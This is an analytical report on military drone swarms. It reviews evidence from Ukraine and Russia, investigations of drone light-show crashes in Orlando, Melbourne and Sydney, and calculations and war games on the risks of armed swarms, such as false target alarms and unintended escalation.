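Marc Lange, a strategic adviser quoted by Kryzhanivska, doesn't believe the companies' assurances. He wrote that Ukrainian drones had long automated the final attack and that the firms don't advertise it. He argued that a person who has to approve each step is too slow in the last seconds. He names no system or attack in his post, so it is weak evidence about what Swarmer's drones do. He may also mean only that software steers a drone into a target that a person has already chosen, a feature Ukrainian companies advertise openly.

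### Cargo flights and waiting drones

The Ukrainian government's most recent account of group control is the Ministry of Defence's *Multi-drone control*, published on 6 November 2026. It reports that a battalion called the Da Vinci Wolves flies groups of cargo drones to the front without satellite positioning. The operator marks an area on a map, and the system calculates routes that avoid collisions between the drones. They take off one after another. The operator can switch between drones with a click and flies each by hand only in the final minutes.

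Suppose each drone flies by itself for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of manual control. By the fan-out formula, one operator can manage (12 + 3) / 3 = 5 drones, as long as their takeoffs are staggered so that they arrive at least 3 minutes apart. Staggered arrivals work well for delivering food and ammunition, but an attack that relied on all five drones arriving together would need more operators.

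The ministry doesn't call this a swarm, and its description doesn't fit one. A central system sets the routes, and the ministry doesn't mention drones taking over each other's deliveries. It says that deliveries doubled within a month, but not how many there were, how many drones flew at once or how many were lost. The battalion may also have received more drones that month. The ministry's claim that the drones are invulnerable to electronic warfare is too strong, because the ministry says they rely on secure communications to navigate, and an enemy can try to jam those.

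According to The Straits Times, a National Guard operator with the call sign Samosud also praises Sine Engineering's Pasika, whose drones circle over an area until an operator gives them targets. Samosud says it has been very effective against massed Russian assaults that might have been too fast for individual drones to stop. Some of that benefit probably comes from having the drones overhead already, which doesn't require them to communicate with each other. A drone launched from 5 km away at 100 km/h takes three minutes to arrive, and an assault group can cross a lot of open ground in that time.

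Auterion, the company behind the January test at Camp Blanding, may have a more capable system in Ukraine. Its chief executive, Lorenz Meier, says its software lets drones divide targets among themselves by priority, and that another drone takes over if one is lost. Auterion has supplied Ukraine with tens of thousands of onboard computers that can run the software. The Straits Times reports only that this swarming capability "may already be in use" there.

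Ukrainian officials are more cautious than the companies. Danylo Tsvok, who runs the defence ministry's AI centre, said swarms were in the test phase, according to blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026), another version of the AFP report. Andrii Lebedenko, deputy commander-in-chief, said projects existed on a small scale and mass deployment was possible in the coming years. In February 2025, Mykhailo Fedorov, now the defence minister, expected the first swarm to be in service by the end of that year.

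These statements are compatible with Swarmer's combat record, because an army can test a weapon in combat, and a few units could have bombed trenches with three drones at a time for two years without swarms becoming part of how the army normally fights. According to Kyiv Post, the military expert Yury Fedorenko said at a drone conference in Lviv that everyone he spoke to asked to see the swarms.

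Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who heads the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, called swarms "totally overhyped". His company sells a competing approach, software that makes each drone more capable by itself, but evidence supports his point. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* cites research by CSIS, a Washington think tank, which found that software that steers an FPV drone through the last part of its flight raised hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%, so one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. The Fourth Law sells such a module for $50 to $100. An army has less reason to coordinate nine drones if one or two can reliably destroy a truck.

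### Russia's V2U

The strongest evidence of Russian swarming concerns the V2U, the attack drone with coloured wings. Ukraine's military intelligence agency published details of the drone in June 2025. According to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), the V2U "may have a swarm capability" if the Ukrainian reports are true.

In the CSIS report *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) goes further and concludes that the V2U is probably fully autonomous. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found a computer powerful enough to recognise targets, but no equipment that would let an operator control the drones. Bondar also cites battlefield reports of V2Us choosing their own targets and coordinating in groups by their markings. However, the CSIS research that The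 Decoder summarises found no fully autonomous weapons on the Ukrainian battlefield. These findings conflict unless that research covers only Ukraine's own drones.

Wreckage is better evidence of autonomy than of swarming. If a drone had no radio, nobody was steering it when it attacked. But finding a wing painted red isn't enough to tell how the drone behind it responded to the colour, because someone would have to watch the group in flight to see that.

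Calibre Defence relays a Ukrainian observer's account that on 24 May 2025 seven V2Us formed a circle above the village of Velykyi Burluk, then dived towards cars and people in its market. The drones may have been coordinating, but seven drones separately following the same coordinates and the same instruction to circle would look much the same from the ground. The Straits Times describes a different colour on each V2U, while Calibre Defence mentions markings on only one of the seven. A clearer sign of coordination would be a drone that attacked a target only after the one ahead of it had missed.

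Russia is also fitting drones with radios that could support a swarm. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, describes Chinese-made mesh modems on the Gerbera, a light drone that Russia often uses as a decoy. It also describes a newer drone with an encrypted link that reaches up to 40 km. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military radio, thinks Russia is preparing to put similar equipment on its Shahed attack drones. He says the equipment allows swarm-like coordination, but a mesh network can also be used just to carry a pilot's commands and video farther.

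### Why the biggest attacks were not swarms

Russia and Ukraine now launch drones at each other in very large numbers. Russia sent more than 1,900 between 22 and 28 November 2026, according to Ukrainian military figures in UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. On the night of 15 November, Ukraine sent 1,336 against 16 Russian regions, its largest attack of the war, according to Gândul's *Cel mai mare bombardament lansat de Ucraina asupra Rusiei*.

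A planner who expects heavy losses can allow for them before launch. Ukraine reported shooting down 871 of the 1,126 jet-powered Shaheds in that November week, or 77%. If each drone's chance of getting through is independent of the others', sending nine at one power station gives a 90% chance that at least one arrives. The drones don't need to exchange messages. This method wastes drones, because on average two of the nine get through, and sometimes four or five do. In a swarm, the surplus drones could divert to another target once the first drone had hit, but there is no public evidence that Shaheds do this.

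Distance also makes it unlikely that Ukraine's 1,336 drones acted as one group. If they were spread evenly over 16 regions, each region would have had about 84, and most of the drones would have been hundreds of kilometres from the rest, far out of range of a small radio. Smaller groups on the same route could still have coordinated, but Gândul doesn't report that they did.

Operation Spiderweb, the 2025 attack on Russian bomber bases, counts as a mass launch rather than a swarm for a similar reason. The bombers were parked, so planners could match drones to targets long before launch, and the drones did not have to act collectively.

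Reports from the front line sometimes infer a swarm only from the number of drones. On 13 March 2026, Russian military commentators described 300 to 400 Ukrainian drones striking a narrow stretch of front to a depth of 20 km. The Straits Times suggests that swarms may have played a role, but several hundred pilots or careful scheduling might also explain the attack.

### A claim of ten drones with no operator

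In June 2026 New Scientist reported a claim by Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, that fully autonomous drones had already killed soldiers. In his account, carried by the Ukrainian news site Holovne v Ukraini, a Ukrainian unit had launched ten quadcopters with AI software about two years earlier towards a section of the front 3 to 5 km away. There they searched for targets and attacked whatever they found. Nobody could watch their video or call them back. Piloted drones sent over afterwards showed that the ten had hit several soldiers and a truck. Kokhanovskyy said this was a test and that his side never extended it.

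This account comes from one developer who was not at the test, and it names no unit or eyewitness. The inspection afterwards is weak evidence because artillery and other drones were also killing people and destroying trucks on that battlefield, and the ten quadcopters had sent back no video of what they had hit. The date is also uncertain. The developer placed the test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar during counter-offensive operations, but Ukraine's large counter-offensive around Bakhmut was in 2023, three years before the article. He may have misjudged the date or meant a smaller local attack.

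None of this makes the claim implausible, because in 2024 it would not have taken a technical breakthrough to send a quadcopter to a set area and have it dive at anything its software labeled a person or a truck. But even if the account is accurate, it describes ten autonomous weapons rather than a swarm. Kokhanovskyy doesn't mention the drones sending each other messages, so two of them could have attacked the same soldier while a third found nothing.

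### What has kept the groups small

Armies want drones that coordinate among themselves partly because of jamming. Cherevko notes that Swarmer's drones are less vulnerable to jamming because they exchange messages over short distances. Jamming is therefore more likely to cut off the operator, who may be kilometres away, than to break up the group. Losing that link is a serious problem if a person must approve the target. In April 2026 Swarmer announced that it would build jam-resistant radios from Himera, another Ukrainian company, into its next generation of software.

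Radio load gets worse with every drone added. At one stage, Cherevko reports, Swarmer's drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their own network. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Kupriienko wants every drone to know everything about all the others. Suppose each one broadcasts its status and every other drone repeats the message once, so that it reaches the whole group. With n drones, one round takes n × n transmissions. If each lasts half a millisecond:

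| Drones | Transmissions per round | Time per round |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 0.005 s |
| 8 | 64 | 0.03 s |
| 25 | 625 | 0.3 s |
| 100 | 10,000 | 5 s |

At 10 m/s, a drone in the group of 100 would fly 50 m between updates. Swarmer's engineers surely use something more efficient, but the calculation helps to explain why groups of three to eight drones work in combat while a group of a hundred was only a plan in 2025. According to The Straits Times, some Ukrainian analysts expect mature swarms of tens of drones to take another two or three years, mainly because mesh networks are hard to enlarge.

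Mixing different kinds of drone is another obstacle. Kryzhanivska reports that developers want aircraft with different speeds, ranges and payloads to work as one group, but expect to start with drones of a single type.

Swarm-capable drones also cost more, which Cherevko says may limit large purchases. Neither Swarmer nor the officer has said how much more. The extra cost is easier to justify on a large quadcopter that drops its bombs and returns, because it is spread over many missions. An FPV drone destroys itself on its first successful attack, along with the computer and radio that let it coordinate.

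## Accident investigations: how large drone fleets fail

Drone light shows provide the best public record of how large groups of drones fail. The drones fly near crowds under civil permissions, so when many fall, civil investigators examine the logs and publish their findings. Three accidents since 2023 brought down about 48, 427 and 89 drones, each within minutes.

These accidents show what can happen when hundreds of drones rely on the same ground station, positioning signals and files, and fly in the same weather, as most swarms would. Failsafes and geofences also work in much the same way in light shows and swarms. The accidents can't show whether flocking rules or task auctions would hold up, because light-show drones don't coordinate in flight. A military swarm would also face harder conditions, since show crews fly for about ten minutes over a site they have surveyed, with nobody trying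 to jam them.

### Orlando: a missing file and a rotated show

On 21 December 2024, Sky Elements prepared 500 drones, each weighing about 1 kg, for a show beside Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes the evening in its *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. About five drones initially failed to accept the launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi and had all 500 on the network about five minutes before the show, then rebooted the whole fleet. All but two drones showed as ready, and the crew removed those two.

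But nobody had sent the launch parameter file, which contained the final flight paths. The drones rose unevenly instead of in their normal even layers. As they moved into their first picture, they shifted position and height, and some collided. One flew towards the audience. It hit a seven-year-old boy in the chest, and he needed surgery, according to ABC News' *FAA probes holiday drone show accident that injured a boy in Florida*.

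Sky Elements recovered about 42 of the affected drones, police recovered one, and five probably sank in the lake. That is about 48 of the 498 drones that took off, or roughly one in ten. The ready signal evidently showed whether each drone was connected and working, but not whether it had the right flight paths.

A second error put the audience in more danger. Sky Elements reviewed the logs and found that the whole show was rotated by 7 degrees, which moves a point 100 m from the centre of rotation by 12 m. The geofence, the software boundary meant to protect the crowd, used the same wrong alignment as the flight plan, so it was too close to the audience to protect them. The crew had also set the fence to 5 m instead of the company's standard 1 m, which reduced the safety area further.

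After the collisions, the pilot let the remaining drones finish the show. He judged this safer than pausing, which took several steps and would have required bringing the drones back from the middle of their routes. They landed without further trouble.

The NTSB's preliminary report describes the failed data transfer and the misalignment but leaves the investigation open. The NTSB appears not to have published a final report, so there is no official finding of probable cause. DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, goes too far in writing that the NTSB traced the accident to these two problems. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, suspended a remote pilot's licence over "multiple safety violations" at the show.

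Sky Elements proposed more time on site, more training and a rule that a senior pilot must verify every step before launch. All of these depend on people remembering things under time pressure. Software that prevents a drone's motors from starting unless the drone has the right file would be more reliable.

### Melbourne: wind at twice the limit

The best-documented accident happened on 14 July 2023 at Victoria Harbour in Melbourne, where 427 of 500 drones ended up in the water. Divers recovered 236 of them. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigated for two years and published its findings in *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025).

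The drones weighed 725 g each, and their manufacturer, Damoda, set a wind limit of 8 m/s. Thirteen minutes before launch, the crew measured 7 m/s at ground level. The pilot pointed out that they had not measured the wind at the height of the show, where it is usually stronger, but the crew launched anyway.

| Time after take-off (approximate) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 s | The ground station shows wind of 8 m/s, the limit |
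| 20 s | Wind reaches 9.9 m/s; 85 drones show errors |
| 46 s | The fleet starts to move out over the water |
| 78 s | The pilot orders the fleet to hold position but has not selected any drones |
| 83 s | A second order to hold gets through |
| 86 s | Wind reaches 18.5 m/s |
| 90 s | The pilot notices one drone flying away; the copilot cuts its motors |
| 125–145 s | The ground station loses contact with almost 400 drones |

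The force of the wind grows with the square of its speed, so an 18.5 m/s wind pushes on a drone more than five times as hard as an 8 m/s wind. A drone holds its position by tilting into the wind, and the logs show tilts of up to 53 degrees. At that angle only 60% of the thrust points upwards, so the motors must produce thrust of about 1.7 times the drone's weight to hold its height, and they were already at full throttle. Drones in the upper layers dropped into the lower ones and collided, and most of the fleet sank towards the harbour while still trying to hold position.

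The ATSB isn't entirely consistent about this last step. According to its summary, failsafe modes led most of the drones to descend to the water, but according to its detailed analysis, most were still in hold mode when contact ended. Damoda concluded from the logs that the motors could no longer provide enough lift. Either way, holding position was the wrong response to that wind. Drones that drifted with the wind could have stayed up more easily, but at 18.5 m/s they would have crossed the safety margin around the show in about three seconds.

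The pilot's screen showed a wind reading in the top right corner throughout the flight, which the software calculated from the drones' tilt and motor speed. Damoda had added the reading in a recent update, but neither pilot knew it was there, and the software gave no alarm when the wind passed the limit. The screen also showed which drones were out of position, but the crew did not connect those errors with the wind, and the copilot's job was to watch the sky. The pilot told investigators that they would probably have stopped the show if they had noticed the reading. If they had acted on it at once, they would have had about half a minute before the fleet left the launch site.

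The company, Australian Traffic Network, also had a plan for windy days that allowed the crew to send up one drone first to test the air. The plan was in an appendix that neither pilot knew was attached, and the checklists they used did not mention it. A checklist told the pilot to measure the wind every five minutes "if the pilot has capacity". The pilot did not have capacity because a boat's mast stood in the way of the planned route, and moving the show took 18 of the last 30 minutes. Someone familiar with the software could have moved it in about five.

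There were other pressures to launch. The harbour was closed to boats for only 15 minutes, the client wanted an answer, and the company's new chief executive had come to watch. The copilot, who was also the company's chief pilot, repeatedly said that conditions were suitable. The ATSB concluded that pressure and workload probably contributed to the decision. An army would face all of these problems, and its commanders may have stronger reasons to launch than the organisers of a ticketed event.

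Investigators also checked for sabotage. The drone positions shown on the ground station matched the security-camera footage, which ruled out false satellite signals, and the logs contained no unexplained commands. Without such logs, investigators could easily have mistaken the fleet's sudden scattering for an attack.

### Sydney: the operator's account and the official one

On 25 May 2026, 89 of about 1,000 drones came down during a show over Cockle Bay in central Sydney, but nobody was hurt. Skymagic, the British company that flew them, first said that all 89 had landed in the water (Clarke, 2026, *Nearly 100 drones crash into Sydney Harbour as light show malfunctions*). The later count was 83 in the harbour and six on the ground or on structures, including a bridge (Cove, 2026, *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash sends drones falling*).

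Skymagic blamed "an unforeseen change in the radio frequency environment" after take-off, which made the drones' positions less accurate. Clarke describes this as a change in the frequency that the drones used, which would be a different fault. The fullest version of the company's statement, in Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video As Nearly 90 Drones Plummet*, says that some drones began failsafe landings, and that the pilots then ordered the fleet to stop in the air, assessed the situation and sent the unaffected drones home. A witness quoted in Tomlin's *Drone Shows Look Simple. They Are Not* (2026) saw the drones freeze with flashing lights for about five minutes, which fits this account.

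The ATSB's description of the Melbourne system helps explain how a radio problem can bring down a working drone. Ordinary satellite positioning is accurate only to within several metres, but show drones may fly 1.5 m apart. A receiver at a fixed point on the ground therefore measures the error in the satellite signals, and a radio network sends the correction to the drones, reducing their position errors to centimetres. If a drone loses the correction or the satellite signals, its error may exceed the distance to its neighbours, so landing immediately is usually safer than continuing. The statements quoted in the press don't specify which signal failed in Sydney.

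Some of the drones may also have lost power at the geofence. In Melbourne, a drone that crossed the fence would turn back automatically, and if it stayed outside, its motors would shut off. A drone with inaccurate position data could drift across a fence and trigger the same sequence, but this has not been confirmed in Sydney. Skymagic describes landings and says that no drone breached the safety boundary. A harbour worker heard drones "smash onto the cement marina", which suggests that some hit the ground harder than in a controlled landing, but collisions in the air could also explain that.

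The same worker told reporters that drones looked "well and truly outside their flying zones" and fell within metres of people, according to Republic World's *Sydney Sky Show Spirals As 89 Drones Crash Into Cockle Bay*. The festival told SBS News that, to its knowledge, no drones had landed outside the exclusion zone, the area closed to the public. Both accounts could be right if the workers were inside that zone.

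Official findings are not yet available. ATSB (2026) confirms that 89 drones were lost in "water and ground collisions" and lists "Datalink" among the accident's categories, but this classification does not establish the cause. The ATSB expected to complete its investigation in the last quarter of 2026.

DroneXL argues that Skymagic should have foreseen the problem, because a harbour full of phones, marine radios and public Wi-Fi is a difficult place for radio. The criticism is reasonable, but the Melbourne crew had checked the spectrum and found nothing unusual, and a survey can't detect a transmitter that someone switches on after take-off.

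### Why 89 losses point to a shared cause

If each of 1,000 drones has a 1% chance of failing during a show, independently of the others, 10 will fail on average. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3, so about 19 shows in 20 will have between 4 and 16 failures. The chance of 89 or more failures is less than 1 in 10⁵⁰.

The failures were far more likely to be linked than to come from each drone having a 9% chance of failing on its own. At that rate, 89 losses would be normal, but nearly every show would lose dozens of drones. Failures are linked when one fault affects many drones at once, which engineers call common-cause failure, or when one drone knocks others down. Both probably happened in Orlando, since the whole fleet lacked the file but only drones whose paths crossed would have collided.

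A shared cause doesn't have to bring down every drone it reaches. About 911 drones returned in Sydney, so DroneXL's claim that every drone triggered its failsafe can't be right. The harbour worker saw the first ones fall on the southern side of the bay, which would fit a local disturbance, though this is one person's impression.

Common-cause failure weakens one of the main arguments for swarms, that the group can keep working when it loses members. Suppose a task needs eight drones and an army sends ten, each with a 1% chance of failing. If failures are independent, the chance of losing three or more is about 1 in 8,800. If there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fault that disables the whole group, such as a bad file, the mission fails about once in 900 attempts. Sending 15 drones reduces mission failures from independent faults to less than one in a trillion, but the shared fault still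 stops one mission in 1,000 because the extra drones have it too.

A swarm that automatically replaces lost drones might make such an accident worse. If the cause is a gust front or a jammer, the swarm will send its reserves into the same danger one after another. Because three independent losses among ten drones are so rare, the swarm should stop sending replacements after the third loss until someone knows the cause.

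Communication between drones could also help. In Melbourne, the ground station worked out the wind speed from the drones' movements. If the drones had shared such readings with each other, they could have turned back when the first one met the strong wind, without waiting for a pilot to notice the wind speed in the corner of a screen.

### How a failsafe can move the danger

Every failsafe depends on some condition that the original fault may have removed:

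| Failsafe | What it needs | Where the danger goes |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | A reliable position, enough thrust for the wind and spare battery | The drone may sink, or run out of power later |
| Return | A reliable position and a clear route | Drones may collide on the way back |
| Land on the spot | Safe ground or water below | Whatever is underneath |
| Cut the motors | Almost nothing | Anyone under the falling drone |

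The Melbourne drones had no sensors for avoiding one another, so although sending one home was routine, sending all 500 home at once would probably have caused many collisions. Designers often choose a failsafe for a single drone, so they need to test what happens when the whole group uses it at once. Drones that exchange positions could take turns, unless the fault has also cut off their messages.

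A swarm on a long watch may not have enough energy left to hover when it is ordered to stop. For example, a drone that can fly for 30 minutes and still keep a fifth of its battery in reserve can fly for about seven and a half minutes on that reserve. If the order arrives just as the drone is about to go home, a hold as long as the one reported in Sydney would use two thirds of the reserve.

Landing on the spot worked fairly well in Sydney because most of the fleet was over water. Over a street, the same response could bring 89 drones down among pedestrians. Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts argue in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work*, republished by ScienceAlert (2026), that an autonomous aircraft in trouble must find possible landing places, compare their risks and still be able to reach the best one. This takes cameras and computing power that light-show drones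 usually lack. Landing on the spot also carries a risk for military drones, because if one comes down in enemy-held territory, the enemy can capture it intact.

Cutting the motors keeps a drone from flying farther away, but it makes the impact much harder. A 725 g drone that lands at 2 m/s hits the ground with about 1.5 joules. If its motors stop at 100 m, it can hit with up to about 700 joules, though air resistance will reduce this.

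A falling drone also keeps moving sideways, so crews need a wide buffer between the geofence and the public. A fall from 126 m, the planned height in Melbourne, takes about five seconds without air resistance. In that time, a drone moving sideways at 14 m/s travels about 70 m. If wind adds another 8 m/s, it travels about 110 m. The ATSB found that the company's rules required a 70 m buffer for shows of up to 120 m, but the actual buffer was only 47 to 54 m. In that night's wind, which also made drones more likely to cross the geofence, the buffer should have been more than 100 m.

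A geofence is also weak because the drone checks the boundary against its own position estimate. If that estimate is wrong by 10 m, the drone can be 10 m outside the fence without triggering a response. A second source of position, such as radio ranging from ground beacons, would make the fence less dependent on the satellite signals that the drone also uses to navigate.

### What might have prevented the accidents

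A better check before launch would probably have made the biggest difference in Orlando and Melbourne. In Orlando, each drone could have sent back a checksum, a short number calculated from its stored flight paths, and the ground station could have blocked the launch until every checksum was correct. This would have caught the missing file but might not have caught the rotation. If the crew had entered the wrong angle before making the file, the checksums would have matched even though the paths were wrong. To find that kind of error, someone has to compare the plan with the site, for example by placing one drone on a surveyed corner and reading its position.

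The ATSB considered it highly likely that a single test drone in Melbourne would have encountered the same wind as the fleet. Australian Traffic Network has since introduced such test flights, along with a second fully approved pilot and several points during launch at which the crew must decide whether to continue. Investigators also recommended an alarm for excessive wind. Damoda said this was technically possible but did not commit to adding one.

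A separate safety link, a second radio that can stop the drones if the main one fails, would have helped little in these accidents. In Melbourne, the drones received the order to hold position but lacked the power to do so. In Orlando, the pilot decided not to stop the show. In Sydney, the stop command worked, according to Skymagic, so a backup for positioning would have been more useful. A military swarm would still need a second link, because an enemy would try to jam the first.

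Larger buffers protect people from problems the crew didn't foresee, though they wouldn't have saved any of the drones. They might have mattered most in Orlando, but the NTSB doesn't report how far the drone that hit the boy had strayed, so it is unclear how large a buffer would have been enough.

### How accidents add up

Even a fleet of reliable drones will have regular crashes if it flies often enough. Under the battery rotation assumptions used earlier, keeping ten quadcopters on station around the clock takes 720 flights a day, or 262,800 a year. With one crash per 10,000 flights, the fleet would lose about 26 drones a year, or one every two weeks. Winged drones that need only 160 flights a day would crash about six times a year at the same rate.

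The number of people hurt depends mostly on what the drones fall on. Suppose a falling drone hits anyone within an area of one square metre. In a district with 5,000 people per square kilometre, all of them outdoors, about one crash in 200 would hit someone, so 26 crashes a year would hit about one person every eight years. In a crowd with one person per square metre, nearly every crash would hit someone. This helps explain why 89 falling drones injured nobody in Sydney, while a smaller accident in Orlando seriously injured a child.

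An average crash rate also doesn't show that one cause can bring down many drones at once. To average one loss per 10,000 flights after losing 427 drones in Melbourne, the operator would have to fly about 8,500 more shows of that size without losing another. A unit that plans for one crash every two weeks may have enough spare drones for years of ordinary losses and still lose the whole group on one windy evening.

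Military trials have added very little to this record. The clearest failure in the public accounts happened at T-REX, where two drones lost their connection for unexplained reasons. Nobody has published how often the safety pilots in Wales had to take over. The armies and companies that run trials largely decide what to release, so a lack of reported crashes is weak evidence that there were none.

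The trials are also too small to establish a crash rate. If all 18 drones at Grafenwoehr flew without crashing, that would show only that the crash rate was probably below about 15%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 flights without a crash. Ten drones on constant watch would complete that many in 42 days, but if the weather stayed calm, the flights would show little about how the group would fly in wind like Melbourne's.

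## Risks of armed swarms: what analysis and simulation suggest

No armed force has published an accident record for armed swarms. Accidents at drone light shows illustrate how a fleet can fall out of the sky, but they can't be used to estimate how often an armed swarm would attack the wrong vehicle. The evidence on that comes from calculations, war games and argument. The calculations depend on error rates, which for swarms are mostly guesses. War games show how particular people behaved in an invented crisis. The arguments are often sensible, but hardly anyone has tested them.

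Many dangers that people attribute to swarms also exist with a single autonomous drone or a mass launch. Coordination makes some worse and can reduce others.

### Mistaken targets

Even an accurate detector can raise many false alarms when nearly everything it scans is civilian. Suppose an area contains 1,000 civilian objects and 10 military ones, and the detector flags 95% of the military objects and 1% of the civilian ones. On average, it raises 9.5 true alarms and 10 false ones, so slightly more than half of its alarms are false.

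A second drone can check the flagged objects, which takes little flying because there are only about 20. If its errors are independent of the first drone's, it wrongly confirms 1% of the 10 false alarms, or 0.1 on average. But if both drones have the same camera and software, the second may repeat the first one's mistakes, and in the worst case the check removes no false alarms. For example, both could misidentify a van with a drainpipe on its roof as a rocket launcher.

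Ten drones that all look at everything can do much better than one or much worse, depending on how many must agree:

| Rule for marking a target | False alarms | Real targets found |
|---|---|---|
| One drone looks | 10 | 9.5 |
| Two must agree, independent errors | 0.1 | 9.0 |
| Two must agree, second repeats one false alarm in ten | 1.1 | 9.0 |
| Two must agree, identical errors | 10 | 9.5 |
| Any one of ten is enough, independent errors | 96 | 10 |
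| Three of ten must agree, independent errors | 0.1 | 10 |

If the second drone repeats one in ten of the first drone's false alarms, its check still removes almost 90% of them, but about 11 times as many get through as would if their errors were independent. To keep errors independent, a swarm needs drones that look from different angles, use different sensors or run software trained on different pictures. Mixing manufacturers, as the Pentagon's Swarm Forge project does, would help only if their recognition software also differs. A person can also provide a separate check, unless automation bias leads them to approve whatever the software suggests.

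The number of false alarms also depends on how many civilian objects are in the search area. With 10,000 civilian objects instead of 1,000, the same detector raises 100 false alarms alongside 9.5 true ones. Among 20 civilian ships and 10 warships, it raises one false alarm in five searches. In an article for the Modern War Institute, the American security consultant Zachary Kallenborn also expects target recognition to be easier at sea, because nothing blocks the view and warships look distinctive, but he still considers it a major challenge.

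A swarm would have the same proportion of false alarms as a single drone with the same detector, but it examines more objects per hour, so it makes more mistakes per hour. If it's allowed to attack on its own, it can also act on all of those mistakes before anyone notices the first.

### Errors on a shared map

Drones that coordinate often share a map of what they have found. When one flags an object, it broadcasts the object's position and a label, and the others add both to their copies of the map. An auction may then assign a different drone to attack. If that drone doesn't check the object with its own sensors, the attack depends entirely on the first drone's label.

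The drones can also overestimate the probability that an object is military by counting one sighting twice. In the example, the odds that an object is military are 1 to 100 before any drone looks at it. An alarm multiplies these odds by 95, because the detector is 95 times as likely to flag a military object as a civilian one. The odds are now 95 to 100, a probability of 49%. Another drone might then receive the report twice, once directly and once from a neighbour that passed it on as its own. If it treats these as separate sightings, it multiplies the odds by 95 again and calculates a probability of 99%, although no drone has taken a second look. Engineers can prevent this by attaching the original observer's identity and the time to each report.

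The time of a mark is also useful because vehicles move, so an old mark may lead a drone to whatever has since stopped in the same place.

Kallenborn (2020), in *In Defense of ‘WMD’*, warns that one drone might mistake civilian vehicles for military transports and signal to the rest of the swarm that they are acceptable targets. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, gives the example of a drone that selects a school bus as a target, leading the others to attack more school buses.

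If one drone mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and shares the bus's position, other drones may attack whatever is there. Its error would spread to other buses only if it could also change what the other drones accept as a target, and a designer can forbid such changes during flight. But if all the drones run software that confuses buses with troop carriers, each will make the mistake separately, so a mass launch of drones that don't communicate would be just as dangerous as a swarm.

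Neither Kallenborn nor Viveros Álvarez reports a simulation or flight test of an error spreading in this way. The closest evidence is the mathematics of consensus, where one drone repeatedly broadcasting the same wrong value can pull all the others towards that value. This makes the warning credible, but it does not show how often such errors would spread in a swarm that checks its targets.

### Lost links and false information

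When a swarm loses some of its radio links, it may split into groups with different maps. One group may have received the operator's order to remove a target from the list while another is still set to attack it. In a cautious design, approvals expire after a short time, so a drone that has received no new messages breaks off its attack. Jamming can then stop legitimate attacks too, which gives commanders a reason to choose a longer limit.

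False positioning signals can shift the swarm's whole map, including the areas that the drones must not attack. Drones that measure the distances between them can detect when one drone's reported position doesn't match those measurements. They can't detect an error that shifts every drone by the same amount unless they compare their positions with something outside the swarm, such as landmarks.

A faulty or captured drone is dangerous because the others rely on its reports. The swarm can limit the damage by never letting one drone add a target alone. The rule of three in ten also helps, because a single bad drone can't create a target unless two others make the same mistake.

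A swarm that coordinates by exchanging messages is vulnerable to attempts to disrupt them. Drones launched en masse without exchanging messages don't have this weakness, as Kallenborn (2020) points out in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* He also warns that faults can be hard to find in a system as complex as a swarm, whether they arise by accident or are introduced by a cyberattack.

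### Reacting faster than commanders

If both sides in a crisis have automated forces, fighting could begin and spread before either commander knows about it. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear of such "flash wars", in which the speed of autonomous weapons could lead to escalation that nobody intended.

However fast two swarms react, an exchange of attacks grows only if each attack provokes more than one response on average. Suppose two swarms are patrolling opposite sides of a border, and one drone attacks by mistake. Let r be the average number of attacks the other side makes in response to each attack. If r is 0.5, the exchange dies out after two attacks on average, because 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If r is 2 and each response takes a second, there will have been an average of 255 attacks after seven seconds, before an officer who needs a minute to read the first alert could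 intervene.

Faster reactions leave less time to stop an exchange, but r determines whether it grows. A swarm may well have a higher r than separate drones, because a drone that detects an attack can alert many others, which can all respond at once. Requiring a person's approval before any drone responds on behalf of another would keep r down. Nobody has published a measurement of r for real systems.

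*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research institute RAND, describes a war game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. To signal resolve, players also changed how much autonomy their systems had. This is risky because a commander who gives machines more freedom also gives up some ability to stop them. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially an opponent's attempts to de-escalate.

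RAND calls this work exploratory. One game can show that a chain of events is possible, but not how likely it is. The game also covered autonomous systems in general, so it can't isolate the effect of drones coordinating with each other.

Other war games suggest that drones can make a crisis less dangerous. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2018) argues that drones make countries use force more often but help limit escalation once a crisis has begun. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to respond to a fictional country's shooting down of an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. He told four teams that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and three that it had a crew of four, all of whom had died.

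All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes. The teams that lost a drone recommended no strikes and preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or a show of force. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that the three strike recommendations came from exactly the three teams that lost a crew. A survey of 158 American officers also found that they favoured a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

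But the teams were responding to the loss of one large, remotely piloted drone. They had half an hour to think, so the games can't show what would happen if software responded in half a second. Lin-Greenberg also notes that repeated losses could provoke a stronger reaction, and destroying a swarm inflicts many losses at once. Military Times asks whether Chinese or Russian officers would respond in the same way. In a separate game, Lin-Greenberg found that players may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones in the first place.

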